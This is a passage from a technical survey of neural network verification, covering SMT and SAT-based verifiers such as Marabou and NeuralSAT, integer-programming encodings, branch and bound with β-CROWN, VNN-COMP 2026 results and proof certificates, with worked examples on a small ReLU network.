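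Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019. It kept Reluplex's combination of simplex and case splitting, but supported more types of units and computed tighter bounds. Version 2.0 reduced the computation needed for splitting by treating each case as a change of bounds. The version that Duong and colleagues compared with their own tool in 2023 did not learn clauses.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes PICID, a method since added to Marabou. When a subproblem has no solution, PICID identifies which ReLU cases contributed to the weighted sum that proves this. Marabou then excludes that combination of cases from the rest of the search.

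### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, by Duong and colleagues, keeps the full DPLL(T) loop. The ReLU cases remain Boolean variables, and the theory solver combines linear programming with linear bound propagation. The theory solver first tests the linear constraints for the chosen cases. If they have a solution, it computes bounds on the outputs and reports a conflict if these bounds rule out a violation. It also computes bounds on the hidden neurons and sets the Boolean variable of every ReLU that the current choices have made stable. Setting these variables is called theory propagation.

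One of their examples has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. The network computes

p = ReLU(−0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 1), q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = −p + q − 1.

The task is to prove y ≤ 0. The initial bounds only show y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT guesses that q is inactive. The bound then falls to −1, which rules out a violation, so the solver records that q must be active. With q active, the input of p is at least 0.5, so theory propagation makes p active. The remaining constraints are all linear and have no solution, which completes the proof after one guess for two ReLUs.

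NeuralSAT also restarts its search after about 300 steps or 50 seconds. It discards its guesses and begins again with a different order of ReLUs, but it keeps the learned clauses, which remain valid under any order because they follow from the formula itself. Duong and colleagues point out that restarting would help little without clause learning, because the verifier would carry nothing over from the earlier search.

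On one difficult benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 53% more problems with clause learning and restarts than without them. This is better evidence for clause learning than NeuralSAT's clear advantage over Marabou, because the two tools differ in many other ways. However, the figure comes from only one benchmark and does not separate the effect of learning from that of restarting.

Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT placed second in the 2025 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that it placed fourth in 2026. Marabou is not listed as a participant in either year. VeriStable, from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), reuses NeuralSAT's components, and DeepCDCL, like NeuralSAT, uses conflict clauses to exclude parts of the search.

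### Reusing clauses in later queries

Developers often check the same network many times, for example when they search for ρ by bisection. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows when a verifier can reuse clauses from an earlier query. The new query must use the same network, and its constraints must allow only inputs and outputs that the earlier query also allowed.

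In the example network, the clause ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ was derived using the bound x ≤ 7/4, so it remains valid for every smaller ε, and a bisection step that shrinks the box can reuse it. It would be wrong for the larger ε = 3, because both ReLUs are active at every counterexample. The clause a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ was derived without using the box, so it holds for any ε.

If the weights change, even this clause may no longer hold. *MUC-G4* (2025) addresses this harder case for compressed networks, starting from the search tree that a complete verifier produced for the original network.

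### Looking for lemmas before a conflict

The methods described so far learn only from failures. Modern SAT solvers also regularly interrupt the search to derive useful facts, a technique called inprocessing. Davis and Wu introduced inprocessing to neural network verification in 2026.

Their method tries both cases of every unstable ReLU and quickly recomputes the bounds each time. If the bounds rule out one case, the other must hold. If one case forces another ReLU into one of its cases, the method records that implication. In the example network, setting a₂ to true gives x ≥ 1 and forces a₁ to be true. This implication is the clause a₁ ∨ ¬a₂, which the solver in the DPLL(T) trace learned only after a wrong guess. If the bound computation also includes B ≥ A, it rules out both values of a₂, so these trials alone prove robustness for ε = 7/4.

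A SAT solver, CaDiCaL, stores the implications. Before the verifier computes any bounds for a subproblem, CaDiCaL checks whether the cases chosen so far contradict them. The implications also help shorten learned clauses. If a clause forbids a combination of five cases and three of them follow from the other two, it can forbid just those two. Removing a literal doubles the number of patterns a clause excludes. When the search establishes new facts that hold for the whole query, the method tries the remaining unstable ReLUs again.

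Davis and Wu added the new method to Marabou and to α,β-CROWN, which already learned from failed subproblems. Each Marabou query had a limit of 20 minutes on four processor cores. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without and then with the new method.

| Verifier and benchmark | Robustness or safety proven | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
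| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, sentence classification | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, four image benchmarks | 405 → 414 | 307 → 307 | 88 → 79 |

Marabou found 34% more proofs on MNIST, although it spent 19% of its running time there looking for lemmas. On sentence classification, it found 21 fewer counterexamples, which almost cancelled out the gain in proofs. Davis and Wu attribute this drop to chance, because the method changes the search order, so the verifier may reach a subproblem with a counterexample later.

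α,β-CROWN produced only 2% more proofs. It had less room for improvement because its attack found all the counterexamples before the search began and its bounds already settled most other queries. On ACAS Xu, Marabou without the new method left 40 of 163 queries unanswered after 20 minutes, while the three tools that answered every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition took less than two minutes for each. The hardware was different, but a gap this large also suggests that fast, tight bounds matter at least as much as clever ways of keeping track of the cases.

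### Networks that are already Boolean

Some networks compute only with bits, so a verifier can translate them directly into SAT without a theory solver. In a fully binarised network, the inputs, the weights and the unit outputs are all −1 or 1. A unit with a sign function then takes a vote among its inputs, after reversing those with weight −1. Suppose a unit h has three inputs p, q and r with weights 1, 1 and −1, and no added constant. It outputs 1 exactly when at least two of p, q and ¬r are true, which takes six clauses:

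(¬h ∨ p ∨ q) ∧ (¬h ∨ p ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬h ∨ q ∨ ¬r)
∧ (h ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (h ∨ ¬p ∨ r) ∧ (h ∨ ¬q ∨ r).

For units with many inputs, listing all such combinations takes too many clauses, so practical encodings count the votes with extra variables. Jia and Rinard used SAT solving to verify binarised networks in 2020.

Logic-gate networks are simpler still. Each unit is a gate with two inputs that computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Training chooses the functions, while the connections are random and stay fixed. A gate c that computes "p and q" takes only three clauses:

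(¬c ∨ p) ∧ (¬c ∨ q) ∧ (c ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q).

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoding to check fairness and global robustness. The networks have a block of output bits for each class and choose the class with the most ones. The formula compares two blocks without arithmetic by sorting the bits in each. One class then has at least as many ones as another exactly when its sorted block has a 1 in every position where the other's does.

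To check fairness, Kresse and colleagues ask whether two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, can receive different labels. As with monotonicity, the formula contains two copies of the network. It also requires the network's confidence in its first answer to exceed a threshold, where confidence is the winning class's share of all output bits equal to 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no decision with confidence above the threshold depends on the attribute. They search for the lowest threshold at which this holds and check that some input reaches it, since otherwise the result would be meaningless.

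They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five sets of personal data, including credit and court records, and solved the formulas with the SAT solver Kissat. Every query took less than ten seconds for one of the largest networks trained on court records and one of the smallest trained on credit data. The full search for thresholds on gender and ethnicity finished within eight hours for all the networks except those trained on credit data with more than 100 gates per layer. The credit data have 16 features per person, compared with seven to nine in the other sets. A purely Boolean network removes the linear arithmetic, but the number of cases can still grow too large to search with only a few hundred gates.

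## Integer programming and branch and bound

SAT and SMT solvers decide whether a counterexample exists. An optimisation program can settle the same question by finding the smallest margin over all allowed inputs, since the network is robust exactly when this minimum is positive. Bunel and colleagues put every property into this form. When there are several rival labels, Bunel and colleagues add layers at the end of the network that compute the smallest of the rivals' margins, using the identity min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q). A single run then replaces a separate query for each rival. The minimum also measures how close the network comes to a wrong answer.

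### Replacing the disjunction with a 0/1 variable

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, we introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and write

h ≥ 0 ∧ h ≥ z ∧ h ≤ u·a ∧ h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third inequality forces h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last inequality forces h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. These are the two cases of the ReLU. The formula is now a plain conjunction, and the requirement that a be a whole number replaces the disjunction between the cases.

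A solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the upper limit u·a on h rises with a, while the upper limit z − l·(1 − a) falls. They meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u·(z − l)/(u − l). This is the largest possible h, and it lies on the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, so the solver's first linear program is the triangle LP.

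This only works so well if l and u are tight. Many encodings use a single constant M in place of both u and −l, which moves the upper edge to (z + M)/2. Xu and colleagues give a version in which M is the larger of |l| and |u|. For the example network with ε = 7/4, the choice of constants for the second ReLU has a large effect on the first bound:

| Constants for the second ReLU | Upper edge for h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
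|---|---|---|
| l = −11/4, u = 3/4 | 3·(z₂ + 11/4)/14 | −1/8 |
| M = 11/4 | (z₂ + 11/4)/2 | −23/4 |
| M = 1,000 | (z₂ + 1,000)/2 | about −3,496 |

Even M = 11/4 gives a worse bound than simple intervals, which gave −17/4. All three integer programs have the same true minimum, 1, but the solver usually has to try more values of the 0/1 variables to find it when the constant is looser. Gurobi had this disadvantage when Katz and colleagues compared it with Reluplex.

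Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used the version with separate bounds in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Their tool, MIPVerify, also tightens the bounds before the search. According to Xu and colleagues, this preprocessing shrinks the search space by one or more orders of magnitude.

Current verifiers use integer programming only where it works well. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses it on smaller networks, after computing tight bounds on the hidden neurons with other methods.

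### Using fewer 0/1 variables

Xu and colleagues point out that complete verifiers normally make one binary choice per unstable neuron, whichever type of solver they use. Their method, SART, needs fewer. It starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

If |z| has a positive coefficient in the quantity we want to minimise, we can replace |z| with a new variable t and require t ≥ z and t ≥ −z. Minimising pushes t down until it equals |z|, so we don't need a 0/1 variable. If the coefficient is negative, minimising would push t up without limit, so we still need the 0/1 variable.

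The margin of the example network is 1 + 2·h₁ − 7·h₂. The first ReLU has a positive coefficient, so only the second needs a 0/1 variable. The clause units in the 3-SAT network need none for the same reason.

If a neuron receives inputs from p unstable neurons with positive weights and q with negative weights, finding its lowest value takes q variables and finding its highest takes p. Together, the two problems need p + q variables instead of 2·(p + q), the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues prove for the last layer. The harder of the two problems is easiest when p and q are equal or differ by one, so Xu and colleagues suggest designing networks with this balance.

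They also prove that, unless P = NP, earlier layers do not allow the same saving for networks in general. But if a larger output from an early neuron in a particular network can only raise the margin, that neuron needs no 0/1 variable either, however many layers follow it.

Their verifier, LayerABS, treats each hidden layer in turn as the last one to get the saving throughout the network. The resulting bounds make some neurons in later layers stable, which removes their variables altogether. Xu and colleagues report that the encoding alone cuts verification time by up to 34.4% compared with standard integer programming. LayerABS cuts it by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify and 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, and lowers timeout rates by up to 22% and 40%, respectively. These are the best results across several benchmarks, so typical gains are smaller.

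### Bounding and splitting

Integer solvers choose values for the 0/1 variables by branch and bound, an optimisation method from 1960. Bunel and colleagues showed that it also describes most other complete verifiers. The method keeps a list of subproblems, each covering part of the allowed inputs, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and split it, either by fixing the case of an unstable ReLU or by cutting the input box.
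2. For each part, compute a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation.
3. Run the network on some input in the part. Its margin is an upper bound on the minimum.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above the best upper bound so far, and put the others on the list.

The search ends when the best upper bound and the smallest remaining lower bound are close enough. If we only want to know whether the network is robust, we can set the upper bound to 0 at the start. The verifier then discards every part with a positive lower bound. If no parts remain, the network is robust. Any input found with a negative margin is a counterexample.

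For the example network with ε = 7/4, the triangle LP gives a lower bound of −1/8, with its solution at x = −1. The real margin there is 1, so the minimum lies somewhere between −1/8 and 1. The next step is to split, and there are several ways of doing it:

| Split | Lower bound, first part | Lower bound, second part |
|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU (inactive, active) | 1 | 5/4 |
| First ReLU (inactive, active), with the old bounds on z₂ | −1/8 | −1/8 |
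| First ReLU (inactive, active), with new bounds on z₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Input (x ≤ 0, x ≥ 0), with new bounds on z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 5/4 |

Splitting the second ReLU finishes the proof with two linear programs instead of one for each of the four activation patterns. It also shows that the minimum margin is exactly 1, since the resulting lower bound equals the margin at x = −1.

Splitting the first ReLU helps only if the verifier recomputes the bounds on z₂. In the inactive case, x is at most −1, so z₂ is at most −2 and the second ReLU is stable. In the active case, the lower bound on z₂ rises from −11/4 to −2, which tightens the triangle relaxation of the second ReLU enough to prove the property.

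With ε = 3, no split is necessary. The first linear program has its solution at x = 3 with a margin of −5, and the network's actual margin at that point is also −5.

SMT solvers fit the same pattern. They add B ≥ A to the constraints and test whether a solution exists. Under a given relaxation, the test fails exactly when the smallest margin is positive, so an SMT solver reports a conflict where branch and bound would discard the part. Clause learning then allows one conflict to rule out other parts as well. The methods differ mainly in how they bound and split:

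| Method | Constraints or bounds for each part | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | linear constraints and variable bounds, with ReLU relations repaired one at a time | a ReLU after five repairs |
| Planet | triangle LP | a ReLU chosen by the SAT engine |
| Integer programming | LP with every a between 0 and 1 | a variable a, into 0 and 1 |
| β-CROWN | linear bound propagation | a ReLU |

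### Choosing what to split

Splitting the input box works well if there are few inputs. Halving the box once along each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and splitting along only a few of them may hardly change the bounds. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting either took too much computation or was ineffective for convolutional networks, and developed a rule for splitting ReLUs instead. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA combines the two.

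A good ReLU to split is one whose relaxation causes much of the error in the bound. At the LP's solution for the example network, h₂ is 9/56, although the real output is 0. Since h₂ has coefficient −7 in the margin, this lowers the bound by 9/8, which is the whole difference between 1 and −1/8. For the first ReLU, the relaxed and real outputs are both 0, so this comparison leads to splitting the second ReLU, which is the better choice.

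The most reliable way to choose a split would be to try every one and solve the resulting linear programs, but this takes too long for a large network. Bunel and colleagues' rule is a quick estimate based on the network's structure. Their improved methods were in some cases almost a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers. They identified the remaining bottleneck as the time needed to solve each linear program, which increases greatly as the network grows.

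The order in which a verifier works through the list matters mostly when a counterexample exists, because a proof requires it to deal with every part anyway.

### Splits without linear programs

Linear bound propagation is much faster than an LP solver, but it minimises an expression over a box. A split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which usually cuts through the box at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this problem by building the condition into the expression.

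For the split z ≥ 0, the method subtracts β·z from the lower bound, where β can be any number ≥ 0. On every input that satisfies the split, β·z is nonnegative, so the new expression is no larger than the old one. Its minimum over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the part. For the split z ≤ 0, the method adds β·z instead.

We can follow this on the active case of the first ReLU, with ε = 7/4 and the old bounds on z₂. There h₁ = x + 1, and bound propagation gives

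margin ≥ 0.375 + 0.5·x.

The minimum over the box is −0.5, at x = −7/4. But this input does not belong to the part, which requires x ≥ −1. Subtracting β·(x + 1) with β = 0.5 gives

0.375 + 0.5·x − 0.5·(x + 1) = −0.125.

This is −1/8, the same bound that the linear program gave. The same method improves the bounds on hidden neurons. Subtracting x + 1 from z₂ = x − 1 leaves −2, the tighter lower bound required for the proof.

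The bound is correct even if β is not optimal, so the verifier can improve β and the slopes α by gradient ascent and stop at any time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that this lets a graphics processor (GPU) compute the bounds for thousands of subproblems in parallel as large matrix multiplications. The library behind α,β-CROWN can handle batches of up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

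In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, a procedure that removes regions already proven safe and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons during the search. The team told Kaulen and colleagues that it more than halved both problem size and running time on one task, which was to prove the stability of neural controllers.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes the relaxation's current solution without removing any counterexample. The inequality h₂ ≤ (3/11)·h₁ is a cutting plane. It raised the example network's bound to 1 for ε = 7/4, and with it the verifier doesn't have to split.

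Verifiers can also derive such inequalities from the search. Suppose a verifier has proven the property for all inputs where neuron i is active and neuron j is inactive. Then no counterexample has aᵢ = 1 and aⱼ = 0, which we can write as aᵢ ≤ aⱼ. This inequality contains the same information as the learned clause ¬aᵢ ∨ aⱼ, but it can improve the bound while both variables are still fractional, whereas the clause only takes effect once the solver has fixed one of them.

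Adding a valid inequality doesn't always tighten the linear program's bound. In the example network, a₂ ≤ a₁ is valid because the second ReLU is never active without the first. But the linear program can satisfy this inequality with a₂ = 3/14 and a₁ = 1, so its bound stays at −1/8.

α,β-CROWN includes two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from the search tree. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the benefit of BICCOS as tighter bounds at the start and a shallower search.

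### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the broadest comparison of these methods. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues ran them on 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. The participants chose this track's benchmarks by vote.

Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three tools ran on a machine with 64 cores and no GPU. The time limits in each benchmark were supposed to total at most six hours.

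A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Speed within the time limit did not count. The organisers then scaled the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
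| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple, which came ninth, never splits, so its result gives some idea of what branch and bound adds. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple had no GPU. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, the two found 120 and 121 proofs, so those queries hardly needed splitting.

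α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Its developers also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which could have given it an advantage. But vibecheck scored slightly more on those seven, 646.1 points against 643.9, so they do not explain the order of the top two. The scaling matters more. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck 22, and this difference of 14 answers was worth 38.9 points. The final gap between the tools was 65.4 points.

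NeuralSAT lost third place because of penalties for wrong answers. It answered 89% of the sentence-classification queries correctly, but the penalties reduced its score for that benchmark to zero.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from their instructions. It combines a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver, which they describe as "maybe new", with several known methods, including integer programming and bound propagation with optimised slopes. Vibecheck came second in the competition, which Bak co-organises. This result is good evidence that a small expert team can now rebuild most of the state of the art quickly. The tool gave no wrong answers in the regular track, which is encouraging but does not prove the code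 correct.

### How large a network can be

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to the difficulty of verifying it. The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the competition's largest networks and on two kinds of smaller network that are hard to verify.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
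| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | up to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Image-classifying transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

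The number of neurons that the allowed changes make unstable matters more, as does how loose the relaxation is for those neurons. Changing a single pixel leaves most of VGG16's neurons stable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. By contrast, the transformers are tiny, and each input changes by at most 1/255 of its range, but they multiply variables together and use softmax.

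The benchmark designers had removed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer queries that basic bound propagation could prove, so the success rate would be higher on randomly chosen images. All 36 answers for the traffic-sign classifiers were counterexamples, and no tool in the competition proved robustness for any query on these networks.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, which would be a major advance if the proofs are correct. The benchmark alone cannot confirm that they are. Its designers had removed most queries with adversarial examples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore not reveal an unsound verifier.

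### Where the search runs out of time

Even the best tool can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with a current certified-training method, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
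| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. That is only 5%, but these checks alone used about 35 days of computing time.

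The timeouts also make it impossible to say which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, depending on how the undecided checks would turn out. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though the standard network is proven robust on more images.

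There were far fewer timeouts for ε = 8/255, although the boxes are larger. Each network was trained for its own ε, and training for larger changes probably leaves fewer unstable neurons. Training for larger changes also greatly reduces accuracy, as the table shows.

The competition used 60 of these checks, with more hard ones than a random sample would have. α,β-CROWN answered 38, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

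### Using more than one GPU

Memory is another limit, because verifiers normally keep the whole network and all the coefficients for its bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over two GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the bound coefficients across GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. This network has more than a billion weights, far more than any in the competition, but the experiment only computed bounds, without proving a property. In deeper networks, the method has to fall back on intervals for some hidden neurons. On a six-layer digit classifier, this shifted the output bounds by as much as 792, which makes them useless for most proofs.

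The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. This produces the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on networks with very wide layers.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound. The verifier stores a separate slope α for each neuron in each subproblem, and it processes thousands of subproblems at once. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights saves almost no memory. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with 95 MB of weights, the second technique slightly increased peak memory. The verifier proved the property for that network without any splits.

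Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran branch and bound on one of the competition's transformers, which has about 75,000 parameters. After ten rounds and 78 subproblems, the bounds matched those from a single GPU, but they do not report a proof. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

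## Whether a verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by running the network on the input that comes with it. An "unsatisfiable" answer, which establishes robustness, comes with no such input, and the verifier that produces it is a large program that may contain bugs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes verifying the verifier itself as typically infeasible. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

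### Farkas certificates and proof trees

For a conjunction of linear constraints, the proof consists of the multipliers that add the constraints up to a contradiction. They are called a Farkas certificate, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, whose lemma guarantees that they exist whenever there is no solution. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the constraints as M·v ≤ b, where v contains the variables. A certificate is then a vector y with

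y ≥ 0, yᵀM = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The second condition makes all the variables cancel, and the third leaves a negative number on the right, so the constraints would imply that 0 is at most a negative number. Testing the three conditions requires no search.

A single certificate covers only a conjunction. For a formula with ReLUs, the proof is a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its two cases, and each leaf has a certificate for the constraints that apply there. For the example network with ε = 7/4, splitting the second ReLU was enough, so the tree has two leaves:

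| Second ReLU | Multiplier | Constraint | After multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | 1 | B ≥ A | 1 + 2·h₁ − 7·h₂ ≤ 0 |
| | 2 | h₁ ≥ 0 | −2·h₁ ≤ 0 |
| | 7 | h₂ ≤ 0 | 7·h₂ ≤ 0 |
| | | **Sum** | **1 ≤ 0** |
| active | 1 | B ≥ A | 1 + 2·h₁ − 7·h₂ ≤ 0 |
| | 2 | h₁ ≥ x + 1 | 2x + 2 − 2·h₁ ≤ 0 |
| | 7 | h₂ ≤ x − 1 | 7·h₂ − 7x + 7 ≤ 0 |
| | 5 | x ≤ 7/4 | 5x − 35/4 ≤ 0 |
| | | **Sum** | **5/4 ≤ 0** |

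The constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x + 1 hold in both cases of the first ReLU, so the tree doesn't need to split it. The numbers 1 and 5/4 are also the lower bounds on the margin that branch and bound found for these two cases. This is LP duality again, since the multipliers are a dual solution.

If we replace 7/4 with a general ε, the second sum becomes 10 − 5ε ≤ 0. This is false for every ε below 2, so the same multipliers prove robustness for all of those values. At ε = 2 the sum is 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, and the two labels do tie at x = 2.

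A checker must also confirm that the tree covers every case. The certificate for the inactive case doesn't use ε, so a proof with only that leaf would seem to establish robustness for ε = 3 as well.

Gokavarapu proves that an unsatisfiable conjunction with d variables has a short certificate, with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The active leaf has three variables, x, h₁ and h₂, and its certificate uses four multipliers, the maximum.

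### Proofs from Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof trees to Marabou and tested them on 180 ACAS Xu queries. According to Isac and colleagues, this was the first method for producing proofs for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splitting. In version 2.0, as Wu and colleagues describe it, Marabou adds a node to the tree whenever it splits a ReLU, and stores a vector of multipliers whenever it refutes a case or derives a new bound. If Marabou finds the whole query unsatisfiable, a built-in checker goes through the tree.

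Marabou's certificates take a slightly different form, in which the multipliers apply only to the equations and may be negative. Adding up the multiplied equations gives a weighted sum of variables that must equal 0. If the bounds on the variables force this sum to be negative, the constraints have no solution.

This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers. If the solver returned 7.000001 instead of 7 for the constraint on h₂ in the active case, h₂ would keep a coefficient of 0.000001. Because h₂ lies between 0 and 3/4, the leftover term would be too small to remove the contradiction. The same numbers would fail Gokavarapu's definition because h₂ would not cancel exactly.

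Marabou derives some bounds from a ReLU rather than from the linear equations, so a Farkas certificate alone cannot justify them. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so Marabou can lower a previous input limit of 7 to 5. The proof records such a step as a lemma, which consists of a certificate for the bound on the output and a rule that transfers the bound to the input.

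*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, and that storing a whole proof may require a lot of memory even for a small network. Marabou's encoding of an ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, and Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for one of the properties. We estimate that a proof tree of that size, with one multiplier per equation at each leaf, contains about 22 million numbers and takes up roughly 180 MB before counting any lemmas, compared with less than 0.1 MB for the network itself.

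Isac and colleagues shrink proofs by removing unnecessary lemmas. For each leaf, their method looks up which bounds the certificate uses and which lemmas supplied them, then does the same for the certificates of those lemmas. It deletes the lemmas that none of these certificates use. In the active case of the example, Marabou can infer x ≥ 1 and therefore that the first ReLU is active too. This may help the search, but the certificate in the table doesn't use it, so the method can delete the lemma.

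A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but doesn't need. In one example, the bounds limit a sum to at most −2, and one of these bounds comes from a lemma that lowers a variable's maximum from 1 to 0. With the old maximum, the sum is still at most −1, so the contradiction holds without the lemma.

The best version of the method reduced proof size by 37 to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30 to 88%. The verifier took 7 to 20% longer to run than the earlier proof-producing Marabou, so this figure excludes the basic overhead of producing proofs. The method does not reduce the number of leaves.

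### What the checkers cover

A checked proof covers only the steps that the verifier recorded. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* does not cover this preprocessing. If a preprocessing bug changed x ≤ 3 to x ≤ 7/4 in the example, the checker would accept the two certificates above, even though the network is not robust for ε = 3. Wu and colleagues add that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features.

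The checker can also contain bugs, but it is small enough to verify. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra confirmed the central theorem, that a query has no solution if the checker's form of the Farkas lemma applies. Marabou produces a different kind of certificate from the one this checker uses, so its certificates must be converted, and the conversion is justified by a pen-and-paper proof.

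Rounding errors can still make a certificate invalid. According to *PICID* (2025), Marabou therefore tests each vector before writing it into the proof. If a vector fails, Marabou marks the case "delegated" and leaves it to external solvers with more stable arithmetic, which may repair the proof or expose an error. *PICID* translates the proofs into Alethe, a proof format for SMT solvers.

Gokavarapu proposes separating the solver from the checker more strictly. The solver may use rounded arithmetic internally but must output its multipliers as exact fractions, and the checker calculates only with fractions. This is possible because every weight stored in a network file is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. Similar certificates justify learned bounds. The paper supports the proposal with theorems, checking algorithms and worked examples, but doesn't list measurements on large networks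 among its contributions.

Work on proofs extends beyond Marabou. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who made NeuralSAT, published "Generating and checking DNN verification proofs" in 2026. Zhou and colleagues object that each proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a correct proof applies only to the formula, which uses real numbers. Albarghouthi, for instance, defines a network as a graph of operations on real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the results of most operations. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits.

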